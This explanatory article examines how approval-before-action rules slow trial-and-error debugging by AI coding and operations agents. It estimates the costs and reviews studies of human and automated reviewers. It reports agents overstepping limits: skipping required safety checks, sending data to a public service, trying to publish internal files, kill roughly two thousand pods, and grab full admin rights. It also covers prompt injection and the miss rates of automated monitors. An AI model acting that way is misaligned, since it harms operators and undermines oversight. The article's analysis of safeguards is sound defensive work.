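# Why trial and error is hard for AI agents that must get approval before acting

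## What approval before action means, and why some questions need a trial

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a command line, and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, maintain servers and investigate failures. An agent with a command line can delete a database as easily as it can list files, so many operators require approval before action, which means that an action that changes something runs only after a reviewer has allowed it. The reviewer may be a person or an automated checker, often a second language model. The rule protects state, which is everything an action can alter, including files, installed packages, running programs, databases and outside services.

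The rule hinders a common way of solving technical problems, which is to change something and see what happens. An engineer who cannot tell which of several updated components broke a program will often restore the old version of one and run the program again. This is a trial, a state change that someone makes to test a guess and expects to undo if the guess is wrong. Agents depend on trials as much as engineers do, but an agent that needs approval before acting has to ask for each one.

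### The agent loop

The model in an agent only produces text, and a program called the harness does everything else. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines the harness as the software layer that surrounds a model with tools, memory, permission boundaries and feedback channels.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness combines its own instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model either replies to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, and Bolin notes that a single turn could include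 hundreds of calls.

Everything the model learns about a particular system during a task comes from the prompt, mostly from tool output. If a command has never run, the model can only guess at its result.

The harness passes a tool call that needs approval to the reviewer and runs it only if the reviewer approves. Otherwise, the model receives a refusal instead of the tool's output. When the automated checker in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refuses an action, the model in most sessions gets the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. The model can then look for another approach, but the refusal contains no information about the system under repair, so an agent that was refused permission to install a library knows no more about that library than it did before.

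### What has to wait for approval

Products differ a good deal in how much they hold back, and most offer several settings.

Some agents may only read. *Execute mitigations*, part of Microsoft's manual for an operations agent named Azure SRE Agent, describes a read-only setting for agents that monitor a system and never act on it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a comparable product, DevOps Agent. When an incident occurs, it analyses metrics, logs, code changes and deployment history, then proposes a plan to limit the damage, according to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, reports that the agent could not make changes itself until an update of 25 August 2026. AWS's *What's new* entries call these changes "directed actions" and describe a separate role, with elevated permissions, that customers create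 for them.

Most people probably picture approval before action as approval of each action. Microsoft's *Run modes* shows an example request in which the agent reports that a web service is slow because of high memory use, proposes to restart it, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and displays two buttons, Approve and Deny. Only the agent's administrators may approve. This approval is required only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send an email or post to a chat channel without it unless the customer has added other controls. Claude Code's Manual mode applies the same principle on a programmer's own computer, where reads need no approval but the harness stops for it before most file edits, shell commands and network requests.

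Whether Codex needs approval depends on where it acts. It runs commands in a sandbox, a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on the files and network addresses that a program can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the usual setting lets the agent edit files and run commands inside its working folder without asking, but requires approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. This allows a lot of freedom for writing code but less for tracking down a faulty library, because fetching another version of the library normally means using the network.

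A reviewer can also approve a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes down what it intends to do. In ordinary sessions, the harness blocks edits until the user accepts the plan and decides whether to check each edit or let the work proceed. In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, an account of a year with Azure SRE Agent that Microsoft published in August, Mehta (2026) criticizes both arrangements because approving every step leaves the agent no autonomy and approving only the plan leaves everything after it unchecked. Plans are even weaker for diagnosis, where each step depends on the result of the last. An accurate plan for finding a faulty library amounts to "try the most likely one, then decide".

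Finally, the reviewer can wait for a finished change. GitHub confines its Copilot cloud agent to a branch, a separate copy of the code. The agent submits its work as a draft pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the project, and a person must review and merge it. The agent can try as many changes on its branch as it likes, but by default a person must also approve the automated workflows that test them, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub acknowledges in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that this slows the agent's feedback, and it now lets administrators waive the approval.

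The reviewer is increasingly an automated system rather than a person. When Anthropic published *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) in October 2025, Claude Code asked its user before most changes and commands. The company was already worried about approval fatigue, which is when people pay less attention because they have to approve many actions. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans have started in auto mode, where an automated checker reviews actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Codex still sends requests to the user unless someone configures it to use a reviewer agent. Anthropic still recommends that customers review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production, the live system that people rely on.

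### What approval is for

Approval requirements guard against real risks. Microsoft's engineers had told their agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown. Another time, it needed to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The screenshot was only a test image, but it could as easily have contained a customer's data.

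Anthropic lists three actions that the automated checker stopped inside the company. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a cluster of machines) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. When somebody asked it to arrange read-only access to billing, it tried to get a role with full administrative control.

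No attacker was involved in the two Microsoft cases, and Anthropic mentions none in its three. An attacker can add to the danger through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, log line or file that the agent will read. An agent that follows them might send out the user's login keys or download malware. Anthropic had these cases in mind when it added a sandbox to Claude Code. The automatic reviewer in Codex checks for much the same risks, which OpenAI lists as data leaks, attempts to get at credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destruction.

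Installing a library deserves some of this suspicion because it puts code written by strangers on the machine, and some packages run part of that code during installation. Anthropic's checker allows the agent by default to install libraries that the project's own files already list, and it blocks commands that download code and immediately run it. A version that isn't listed falls between these cases, so the checker must decide whether to allow it.

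Microsoft considers human review the right boundary for irreversible actions with grave consequences, but it objects to requiring review for every action, because then "the human is still operating the system one click at a time".

### A report job that crashes

In a hypothetical example of this conflict, a company runs a program every night on a production server. The program reads the day's orders from a database, builds a spreadsheet and emails it to the managers. A routine update replaces several of the libraries (ready-made packages of code) that the program depends on, and that night the program crashes. The company gives the problem to an agent that may read anything on the server but must get approval before changing anything.

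The agent starts with the logs. The error output lists the function calls in progress when the program failed, which run through three of the updated libraries: a driver that connects to the database, a library that handles tables of data, and one that writes spreadsheets. The program stopped in the spreadsheet library, on a date that the library could not convert. The new spreadsheet library may be stricter about dates, the table library may now pass dates on in a different form, or the database driver may now return them as plain text. The logs are consistent with all three explanations.

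### Reading, simulating and acting

More reading will narrow this down. The agent can look up which versions the update removed, when the job last succeeded, and what the libraries' developers wrote in their release notes. Sometimes that is enough. If the notes for the database driver say that dates now come back as text, the agent has a strong suspect. But release notes cover the changes developers meant to make, and many crashes come from unintended ones. Source code is more complete, and in principle the agent could trace the date through all three libraries, but the outcome also depends on the server's settings and the rows in the database that night. The server's logs cover only what has already happened there. The new table library has never run alongside the old spreadsheet library on this machine, so no log contains the result.

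Reading can also cause harm, although most of the arrangements above allow it without approval. In another of Microsoft's incidents, the agent found a password in a customer's code and copied it into both its report on the investigation and its memory, where it also stored a reminder not to use the password.

An agent can also do a simulation, or dry run, by giving a command with an option that makes the tool print the command's effects without carrying them out. For example, pip, the standard installer for Python packages, can print the versions it would install. For the report job, a dry run might show, before anyone changes the server, that the old spreadsheet library also requires an older table library. Terraform, a program for managing cloud infrastructure, similarly prints the resources it would create, alter or delete. Such a preview helps the reviewer at least as much as the agent,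 because it lists effects that are hard to see from a terse command.

But pip only checks whether the versions are compatible according to the requirements their developers declared. It does not run the report job, so the update that caused the crash may well have passed the same check. The check may also change something, because for some packages pip has to download the source and run part of its build code to find out what they require.

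The remaining option is to run a trial. The agent installs the old version of the spreadsheet library, changes nothing else and runs the job again. If the job finishes, that strongly supports the guess. If it stops on the same date with the same error, that change alone did not fix the problem, and the agent can turn to the table library or the driver. A new error further along may mean that the first fault is gone and had been hiding a second. In each case, the output goes into the prompt, and the model can choose its next request using a fact it could not have learned by reading.

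The drawback of a trial is that it has real effects. Other programs on the server may use the same spreadsheet library and break when its version changes. A rerun that gets far enough will email the managers, and if the figures are wrong, the email can't be taken back. A scratch environment removes much of this danger. It is a disposable copy or private view of a system, where trials can run without altering the original. AWS's *Document history* has a November 2026 entry for a sandbox where its agent can install packages as it works. Every trial on the production server itself still goes to the reviewer.

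The agent asks to install the previous version of the spreadsheet library and rerun the report job. The reviewer wants to know whether this is a good idea, but the agent is asking because it doesn't know, and only the trial would produce the evidence to justify approving it. The restart in Microsoft's example was easier to judge because the agent had a diagnosis and the remedy had a familiar effect. Microsoft is building an independent guard that will score each proposed action on its effect, its target and the strength of the evidence for it. Even a sensible trial will tend to score badly on evidence. Demanding proof in advance would rule out every trial, including the one that would have repaired the job, while accepting plausible guesses would let through several wrong changes to production before the right one. The reviewer can, however, ask what the trial would damage if the guess were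 wrong, and can often find out before anything runs.

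## Estimating what approval costs a series of trials

A single approval may take only a few minutes, but searching for a fault can take many trials, and each trial can need several approvals. The calculations below use invented figures for a case like the report job to illustrate how the waits add up and which assumptions the total depends on.

### The length of a search

Suppose the agent tests one guess at a time, and each guess has the same probability p of being right, whatever the earlier trials showed. Let E be the expected number of trials. The agent has to run at least one trial, and with probability 1 − p that trial fails and the agent needs another E trials on average. Therefore E = 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p. If one guess in five is right, the agent needs five trials on average.

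If a trial requires k approvals that take a minutes each, and then runs for r minutes, the expected length of the search is:

(k × a + r) ÷ p

For the report job, the agent might need approval to download an older version of a library, to install it and to rerun the job. If each approval takes five minutes and the job runs for two, each trial takes 17 minutes and the search of five trials takes 85. The fifteen approvals account for 75 of those minutes. OpenAI has complained of "large productivity costs" when its coding agents must stop every few minutes for authorization.

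Now suppose the agent can run its trials in a scratch environment without approval, and a reviewer then spends 15 minutes on the one change that goes to production. Five trials take ten minutes, and the review brings the total to 25 minutes.

The agent could also test three different guesses at once, each in its own branch. All three are wrong 51.2% of the time (0.8³), so a round succeeds 48.8% of the time and the agent needs 2.05 rounds on average. At two minutes per round plus the review, the total is about 19 minutes. Most of the saving comes from dropping the approvals, since running free trials one by one takes only six minutes longer. Testing in parallel also uses more computing time, equal to about six trials instead of five.

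Some searches take much longer than these averages. About one in nine is still unfinished after ten trials, since 0.8¹⁰ is 0.107. Such a search takes more than three hours if every step needs approval. If trials need no approval, it could finish in 37 minutes, including the review.

The assumption that guesses are independent is pessimistic in one respect, because an agent doesn't need to retry a library it has ruled out. If one of five equally likely libraries is the cause, the agent needs three trials on average, or 51 minutes including approvals. But if the cause is something else, or two libraries cause the crash together, the agent can try all five without finding a fix.

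In other respects, 85 minutes is too low. The agent also has to undo each failed trial, and if that takes one more approval, four failures add 20 minutes. If a request is refused, the agent has waited for nothing. Agents also sometimes fail to complete an action after it has been approved. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), an experiment with several models, this happened with 68 of 3,300 actions that users had approved. In one case the agent confused two addresses, and in another it asked again about an action that already had approval. Those tasks involved orders and addresses rather than software repairs, but at the same rate, about one in four searches with fifteen approvals would include such a failure.

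### When approval hardly matters

The running time is the same under both arrangements, so only the reviewing time differs. Approving every step takes k × a ÷ p minutes on average, and the single review takes 15 minutes. The table shows the total in minutes when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Approval for every step | Free trials, then one review |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 85 | 25 |
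| Each approval takes one minute | 25 | 25 |
| Each approval takes five seconds | 11 | 25 |
| Each trial runs for an hour | 375 | 315 |
| Nine guesses in ten are right | 19 | 17 |
| Five equally likely suspects, tried in turn | 51 | 21 |

Approval hardly matters when the agent is almost sure of its fix. It also matters less when the trials are slow. If the report job takes an hour to run, letting the agent run trials without approval still saves 60 minutes, but out of a total of more than six hours.

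The time per approval makes the most difference. The five-second figure is an assumption from *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for a system that runs coding agents. It is plausible for someone who is already watching the screen and recognizes the command. Few people could judge an unfamiliar change to a server that quickly, so such a fast approval is probably a weak check. An automated checker can answer quickly without a person at the screen, but it can still refuse the trial that the agent needs.

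Some evidence suggests that a person who is present adds little delay to an agent's work. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports times for CowPilot, a web-browsing agent that its user supervises. On standard tasks, the agent's work took 93.1 seconds on average and human intervention took 23.9 seconds. The interventions included more than approvals, and the user was present throughout.

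Waits are much longer when the reviewer has other work to do. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that the median wait for a first review of a code change at Assembled, where Wang is chief technology officer, rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after its engineers adopted coding agents. The figures are the company's own and cover reviews of finished changes, but they show that more requests can lengthen the wait for each one. If fifteen approvals each took 16 hours, the search for the faulty library would last ten days, whereas a single review would delay it by 16 hours.

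Assembled then let an automated reviewer approve low-risk changes, and the number of merged changes rose to 2.4 times its pre-agent level. Large changes, which the automated reviewer generally did not approve, went through 3.5 times as fast as before, probably because people had more time to review them.

Sometimes the delay doesn't matter. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 66% of the deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and another 17% had no explicit limit. Many of these agents did background work that had previously taken people much longer. The report job runs once a night, so a repair that takes 85 minutes may still be in time for the next run, but the reviewer is still interrupted fifteen times.

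Reviewing only at the end can waste time when steps build on one another, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled the total expected time a user spends confirming the agent's work, finding the first error, correcting it and waiting while the agent redoes the later steps. They then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The average completion time fell from 265 seconds with one check at the end to 229 seconds with checks at points chosen using the model. The extra checks shortened the task by about 29% when the agent erred early but lengthened it by 4.5% when it erred late.

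People made these checks after the agent had acted, so the experiment did not measure the cost of getting approval before acting. The tasks also differ from a search for a faulty library. A shopping agent that adds the wrong item carries on, so a person has to notice the mistake. An agent that restores the wrong library will usually find out without help, because the report job will crash again.

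### What a test is worth

When approval is slow, it can also make sense to skip the trial. Suppose the agent has read everything relevant and its leading explanation has a 60% chance of being right. A wrong change to production would lead to 60 minutes of repairs and lost work. If the agent goes straight to production, the expected loss is 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes. A perfect trial would prevent that loss, so it is worth spending at most 24 minutes on one, including the wait for approval.

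The trial described above takes 17 minutes, including its three approvals, and saves an average of seven minutes overall. It would break even with two minutes of running and 22 minutes of approvals, or about seven minutes and 20 seconds per approval. If the reviewer takes longer than that, guessing is faster on average. The change to production needs approval with or without the trial, so that wait doesn't affect the comparison.

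If the test exposed only four out of five wrong fixes, its value would fall to about 19 minutes, and it would no longer be worth running if each approval took more than about five minutes and 45 seconds.

Approval requirements can therefore send more untested changes to production. Somebody who needs the report job to work by the morning has a reason to skip the trial and request only the final change. The reviewer can insist on a test, but the test needs the same slow approvals. OpenAI warns that frustrated users may go further and switch Codex to a mode with no sandbox.

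Even slow approvals are worth waiting for when a mistake would do a lot of damage. If a wrong change could waste ten hours, a perfect test would be worth four hours. Skipping the test is most tempting when the likely damage is moderate. It is also tempting when the person in a hurry would not suffer from a bad change, since that person has little reason to count the full 60 minutes.

The obvious remedy is to make trials easier to approve than changes to production. A trial that needs no approval takes only the two minutes needed to run it. If each mistake wastes 60 minutes, a perfect test that needs no approval saves time on average whenever the chance of being wrong is above one in thirty.

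### Approving a plan or a limit

The reviewer could try to save time by approving the whole investigation in advance. Suppose it has four steps, each of which can end in three ways: the job finishes, stops with the same error or stops with a different one. If each step depends on the previous result, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible paths. A plan that covered them all would have to specify 40 steps, with 1 option for the first step, 3 for the second, 9 for the third and 27 for the fourth.

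In practice the agent would stop once the job finished, which reduces the 81 paths to 31, still more than most people would want to read. A longer plan would not solve the problem, because "a different error" could be almost anything, and the right response depends on the error.

Advance approval works better for an action whose details are already settled. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a single-use pass for such actions. In its example, a team finishes a report before the release time, so the file, destination and account are known. The pass covers only that upload. The agent investigating the report job can't describe its third trial that exactly until it has seen the results of the first two.

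Nobody has to write out all the paths, because "Try older versions of these three libraries until the job finishes" covers most of them. But a reviewer who agrees to that has approved a limit on the agent's actions and left the choice of steps to the agent.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a paper about a system for running scientific computing tasks, describes an agent that may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, partly because it could otherwise edit its own permission settings. It must also ask each time it submits a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Reading never requires approval, so the agent can diagnose a failure quickly.

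The Codex sandbox sets a similar limit, and the automatic reviewer does not check routine actions inside it, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, found that most of the 15 systems it examined for approvals during a run ask about individual commands or calls.

For the report job, the reviewer might allow the agent to install any published version of the three libraries in a scratch copy and rerun the job there for up to an hour, with email switched off. This one approval covers any series of trials within those limits. If the approval takes five minutes, the whole search takes 30 minutes on average, including the final review.

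The reviewer then must consider the worst action that the limit allows, which can be harder than judging one command. A careless limit may restrict almost nothing. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. A Python program can delete files or send data across the network, so those users had lost most of the sandbox's protection.

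### What failed trials leave behind

So far, each trial has started from the same state. But on a real server, a failed trial can leave behind changes that affect later trials.

When the agent installs the old spreadsheet library, pip may also replace the table library with an older version that the old spreadsheet library requires. The job still crashes, so the agent removes the old spreadsheet library and reinstalls the new one. Removing a package with pip does not restore the other packages that changed when it was installed. If the new spreadsheet library also accepts the older table library, pip leaves that older version in place.

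Next, the agent restores the old database driver and reruns the job, which now finishes. The old table library was also in place during this run, so the job may need both. If the agent blames the driver alone and recommends changing only that, production will keep its new table library and the job may crash again the following night.

Residue from earlier trials can also make the right fix appear to fail. The agent might restore the correct library, but the job still crashes because an earlier trial changed another one. If this happened to one correct guess in four, p would fall from 0.2 to 0.15, and the average search with approvals would grow from 85 minutes to 113. That estimate assumes the agent eventually tries the right library again, which it may never do if it has already ruled that library out.

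To avoid this, the agent has to record the version of every package before a trial and restore those versions afterwards. It may also have to restore settings, cached files and database rows. The earlier estimate counted one approval for undoing a trial, but this work could easily require several. An agent with a scratch environment can delete its copy and start the next trial from a fresh one.

### Checking instead of acting

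Perhaps the agent could avoid most trials by checking its commands and reasoning more carefully before it asks to run anything. Checking a command takes little effort. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a tool that examines shell commands without running them. It checks that the syntax is correct, that the program named in the command exists on the machine, and that the program's help text lists the options used.

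Althoubi assembled 9,930 commands for 482 tools, of which 1,986 were valid. He made the invalid ones by altering valid commands, for example by adding an option that did not exist. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but raised false alarms on 10.0% of the valid ones. A version that did not classify some ambiguous options as valid or invalid reduced false alarms to 7.0% without catching fewer errors. On their own, the checks for syntax and missing programs raised no false alarms but caught only half of the invalid commands. Once the verifier had stored a tool's options, a check typically took less than three milliseconds.

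It is less clear how well this works on the mistakes agents actually make, because Althoubi tested only 42 commands written by a language model, and all of them were valid. Still, a check this fast could save a reviewer from spending five minutes on a command that could not run.

The same study found that edits to files can land in the wrong place without causing an error if they identify the text to replace only by its line numbers and somebody has since added or removed a line above it. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Waiting for approval adds to this risk because the file has more time to change. Edits that quote the text to be replaced are much safer, since they can fail visibly when the text no longer matches.

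The agent still doesn't know which library to restore. A command that installs the old spreadsheet library and one that installs the old database driver can both have correct syntax, name real packages and use valid options, but perhaps only one would stop the crash. Althoubi states that his verifier checks whether a command can run as written, not whether it is the right change.

Careful reading can sometimes answer that larger question. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents the same 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in public software projects. In one condition, the agents could run tests and scripts freely. In another, the researchers told them not to run the project's tests and left out the software those tests needed, but the agents could still read and edit the code.

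The restriction made little difference. The table gives the percentage of bugs each of the two commercial agents fixed in two sets of 100.

| Agent | Bug set | Without running tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex | Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex | Verified | 73 | 75 |

The average gap of 1.25 percentage points was not statistically significant. Claude Code also finished in about half the time when it could not run tests. On the bugs they solved either way, both commercial agents edited a correct file more than 95% of the time, with or without tests. Passing the tests they chose to run did not reliably mean that a bug was fixed. Claude Code's own tests passed at least once for 81% of the bugs that it tested but fixed in neither condition. For Codex, the figure was 100%.

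This is the best evidence that agents run code too often, but it doesn't establish that running code is useless. With only 100 bugs in each comparison, just one of the six comparisons, including those for a third, weaker agent, met a formal standard of equivalence. When Lin and colleagues blocked test commands outright for Claude Code, it solved 63 bugs instead of 67.

Better reasoning can also work alongside tests. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a system that raised the share of issues an agent resolved from 53% to 68% by making it reason explicitly about how code would behave. Every version could generate and run tests. The largest gain, from 61% to 68%, came when the agent also worked out the expected results before writing its tests.

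The bugs in SWE-bench are in source code, which the agent can read, but setting up software depends much more on what is already on the machine. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on preparing 994 software projects for use, mostly by installing the packages each project needed. Some agents wrote an installation script without running anything. Others could run up to 30 rounds of commands in a container (an isolated environment) and see the results. With GPT-4o, the scripts written without running anything set up 8.57% of the Java-family projects, while the agent that ran commands set up 29.47%. For Python projects, the figures were 5.47% and 6.69%.

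The scripts written in advance often called tools that the machine did not have. An agent that ran such a command saw the error and could install the tool or choose another. A third kind of agent explored each project's files before writing its script, but it also had to write the script without running it, and with GPT-4o it set up only 1.35% of the Java-family projects. Eliseeva and colleagues suspect that the agent's instructions led it to rely too much on written documentation, which was often poor.

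The gain on Python was probably small because the agent got less useful feedback. Success there meant that an analysis tool found no missing packages anywhere in the project's code. An installation command can finish normally while some packages are still missing, so the agent may have seen nothing wrong. For the Java-family projects, success meant that the project compiled, and a failed compilation produces errors that an agent can act on.

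Eliseeva and colleagues also wrote fixed scripts that followed a standard installation procedure without using a language model. They excluded every project that these scripts could handle, including nearly a third of the Java-family candidates. Those simpler projects needed no agent or trials. On the remaining Java-family projects, the fixed script finished without an error 98.65% of the time, compared with 82.26% for scripts from the GPT-4o agent that ran commands. Yet the fixed script set up none of these projects correctly, so finishing without an error was no evidence that the setup worked.

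Residue may also help explain why some of the agent's scripts failed. Each script contained only commands that had succeeded during the agent's session, but 17.74% of the scripts for Java-family projects failed when Eliseeva and colleagues ran them in a clean container. Some commands may have worked during the session only because an earlier, failed command had left something behind. Residue is unlikely to explain all of these failures, since mismatched Java versions were a common cause.

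The report job resembles the tasks in *EnvBench* more than the bugs in SWE-bench, because the crash depends on installed versions and on the data in the database that night. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might need fewer trials for the same work. Neither experiment made agents wait for permission. No published study appears to have tested the same agents on the same tasks with and without an approval delay, so the estimate of 85 minutes against 25 comes only from arithmetic.

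## Checking what the reviewer can catch

In the report job example, fifteen approvals added 75 minutes to the search for the faulty library. The approvals add protection only if the reviewer stops harmful actions, and in a large test, most human reviewers let one through.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the test in August 2026, alongside Claude Code's change to auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

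Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught just six commands that the checker allowed, so using both reviewers would have cut missed commands from 116 to 110.

People also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

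Suppose one in a hundred searches for a faulty library includes a request that would do serious damage, and every search involves 75 minutes of waiting for approval. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of the dangerous requests, approval saves as much time as it takes only if the damage averages about 920 hours of lost work. If the reviewer caught all of them, that average would only need to be 125 hours.

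The administrator of a production server might do better than these testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace human approval with its own product, and the test used the kind of commands that the checker is meant to block. But the danger in these commands was obvious, and even more people would presumably have approved a dangerous command that looked routine.

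### Approval in ordinary use

When Claude Code asks users to approve a single action, they refuse only 3% of the time. Anthropic reads this as a sign that many people approve without looking, but a low refusal rate can also mean that most requests deserve approval. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

Users refuse 39% of the plans the agent presents. A user may refuse a plan only because they want the work done differently, so the two percentages don't measure the same kind of objection. Still, users evidently read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

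Users' settings are clearer evidence that people find the requests tiresome. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. For 5% of users the rule covered every command, and for another 43% it covered an interpreter such as Python, which has almost the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off.

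Anthropic also looked for real harm by having a language model grade the damage in sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%.

These are shares of flagged sessions only, so we can't tell from them which mode causes more harm overall. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about six in 10,000 manual sessions and seven in 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. People may also choose manual approval for their riskier work.

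Independent studies support the broad picture, although they rely on developers' self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about approvals, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

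Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading files that hold secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers who carefully reviewed most of their agents' code were only slightly less likely than the rest to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%).

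Knowing about the risks did not make people more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have mattered because heavy users might hear of more problems and also approve more requests. The sample came from social media and a paid survey panel, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

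A developer who approves requests carelessly may still supervise the agent in other ways. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, describes people who set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work or review the result.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model of a reviewer who gets tired that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Anthropic's percentages can be used for a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a reviewer who sees every request catches 5% of the dangerous ones late in a session, while a reviewer who sees only a few catches 17%. A filter that selects those few requests would then need to include only about 30% of the dangerous ones for the reviewer to catch as many as when seeing everything. This estimate assumes that reviewers give a short list of requests the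 same attention as the beginning of a long one, which nobody has shown.

### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive reviewer can approve something harmful, because the request usually shows a command and leaves out what the command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study presented at the operating-systems conference SOSP, examined how coding agents had damaged or leaked people's files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent without approvals.)

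The researchers gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were problem reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. In 158 reports, an agent had caused confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define categories of causes, had an agent label all 290, then checked its work and refined the definitions.

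User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, approval had become automatic, for example because the user had switched the requests off. These cases reveal little about how well people judge requests, since there was often no request to judge, but they show what people will do to avoid being asked. In 31 reports, including some of the 80, the request was uninformative.

In one of the study's examples, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file outside the project. The approval request showed a dense shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for both words. It also included an option to stop asking about the command "sed -i", which edits files in place. A person could easily miss that the script changed one word, or that the option would cover edits to other files.

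Short commands can be just as opaque. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file. The request to install an old spreadsheet library gives the package and version, but not what else the installation might change or break.

Blocking commands by name has the same problem. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent forbidden to use the standard delete command can still delete a file with a line of Python. They propose that the file system should record what each command changes, and they built YoloFS to do this.

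Public reports can't show how often any of this happens. Nobody counted the sessions that went well, people are more likely to write about a wiped drive than a small mistake, and a refusal that prevented harm leaves nothing to report. The collection contains 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but these numbers don't show which is safer because we don't know how much people used each product.

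### How an automated checker decides

Auto mode removes most of the waiting for approval. It is now the default mode for Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and make edits inside the project folder without consulting the checker, partly because version control makes those edits easy to review. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the checker, which first makes a quick decision, leaning toward blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.

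The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the checker into approving, and removes tool output to guard against prompt injection. The checker's instructions are to consider a command's real effect and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch of them.

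In Anthropic's test on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In another test, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

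Results from other tests vary with the difficulty of the cases. The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an outside test that deliberately used requests with unclear targets and limits. In that test, the checker missed as many as 81% of dangerous actions, and 36.8% of actions fell outside its scope.

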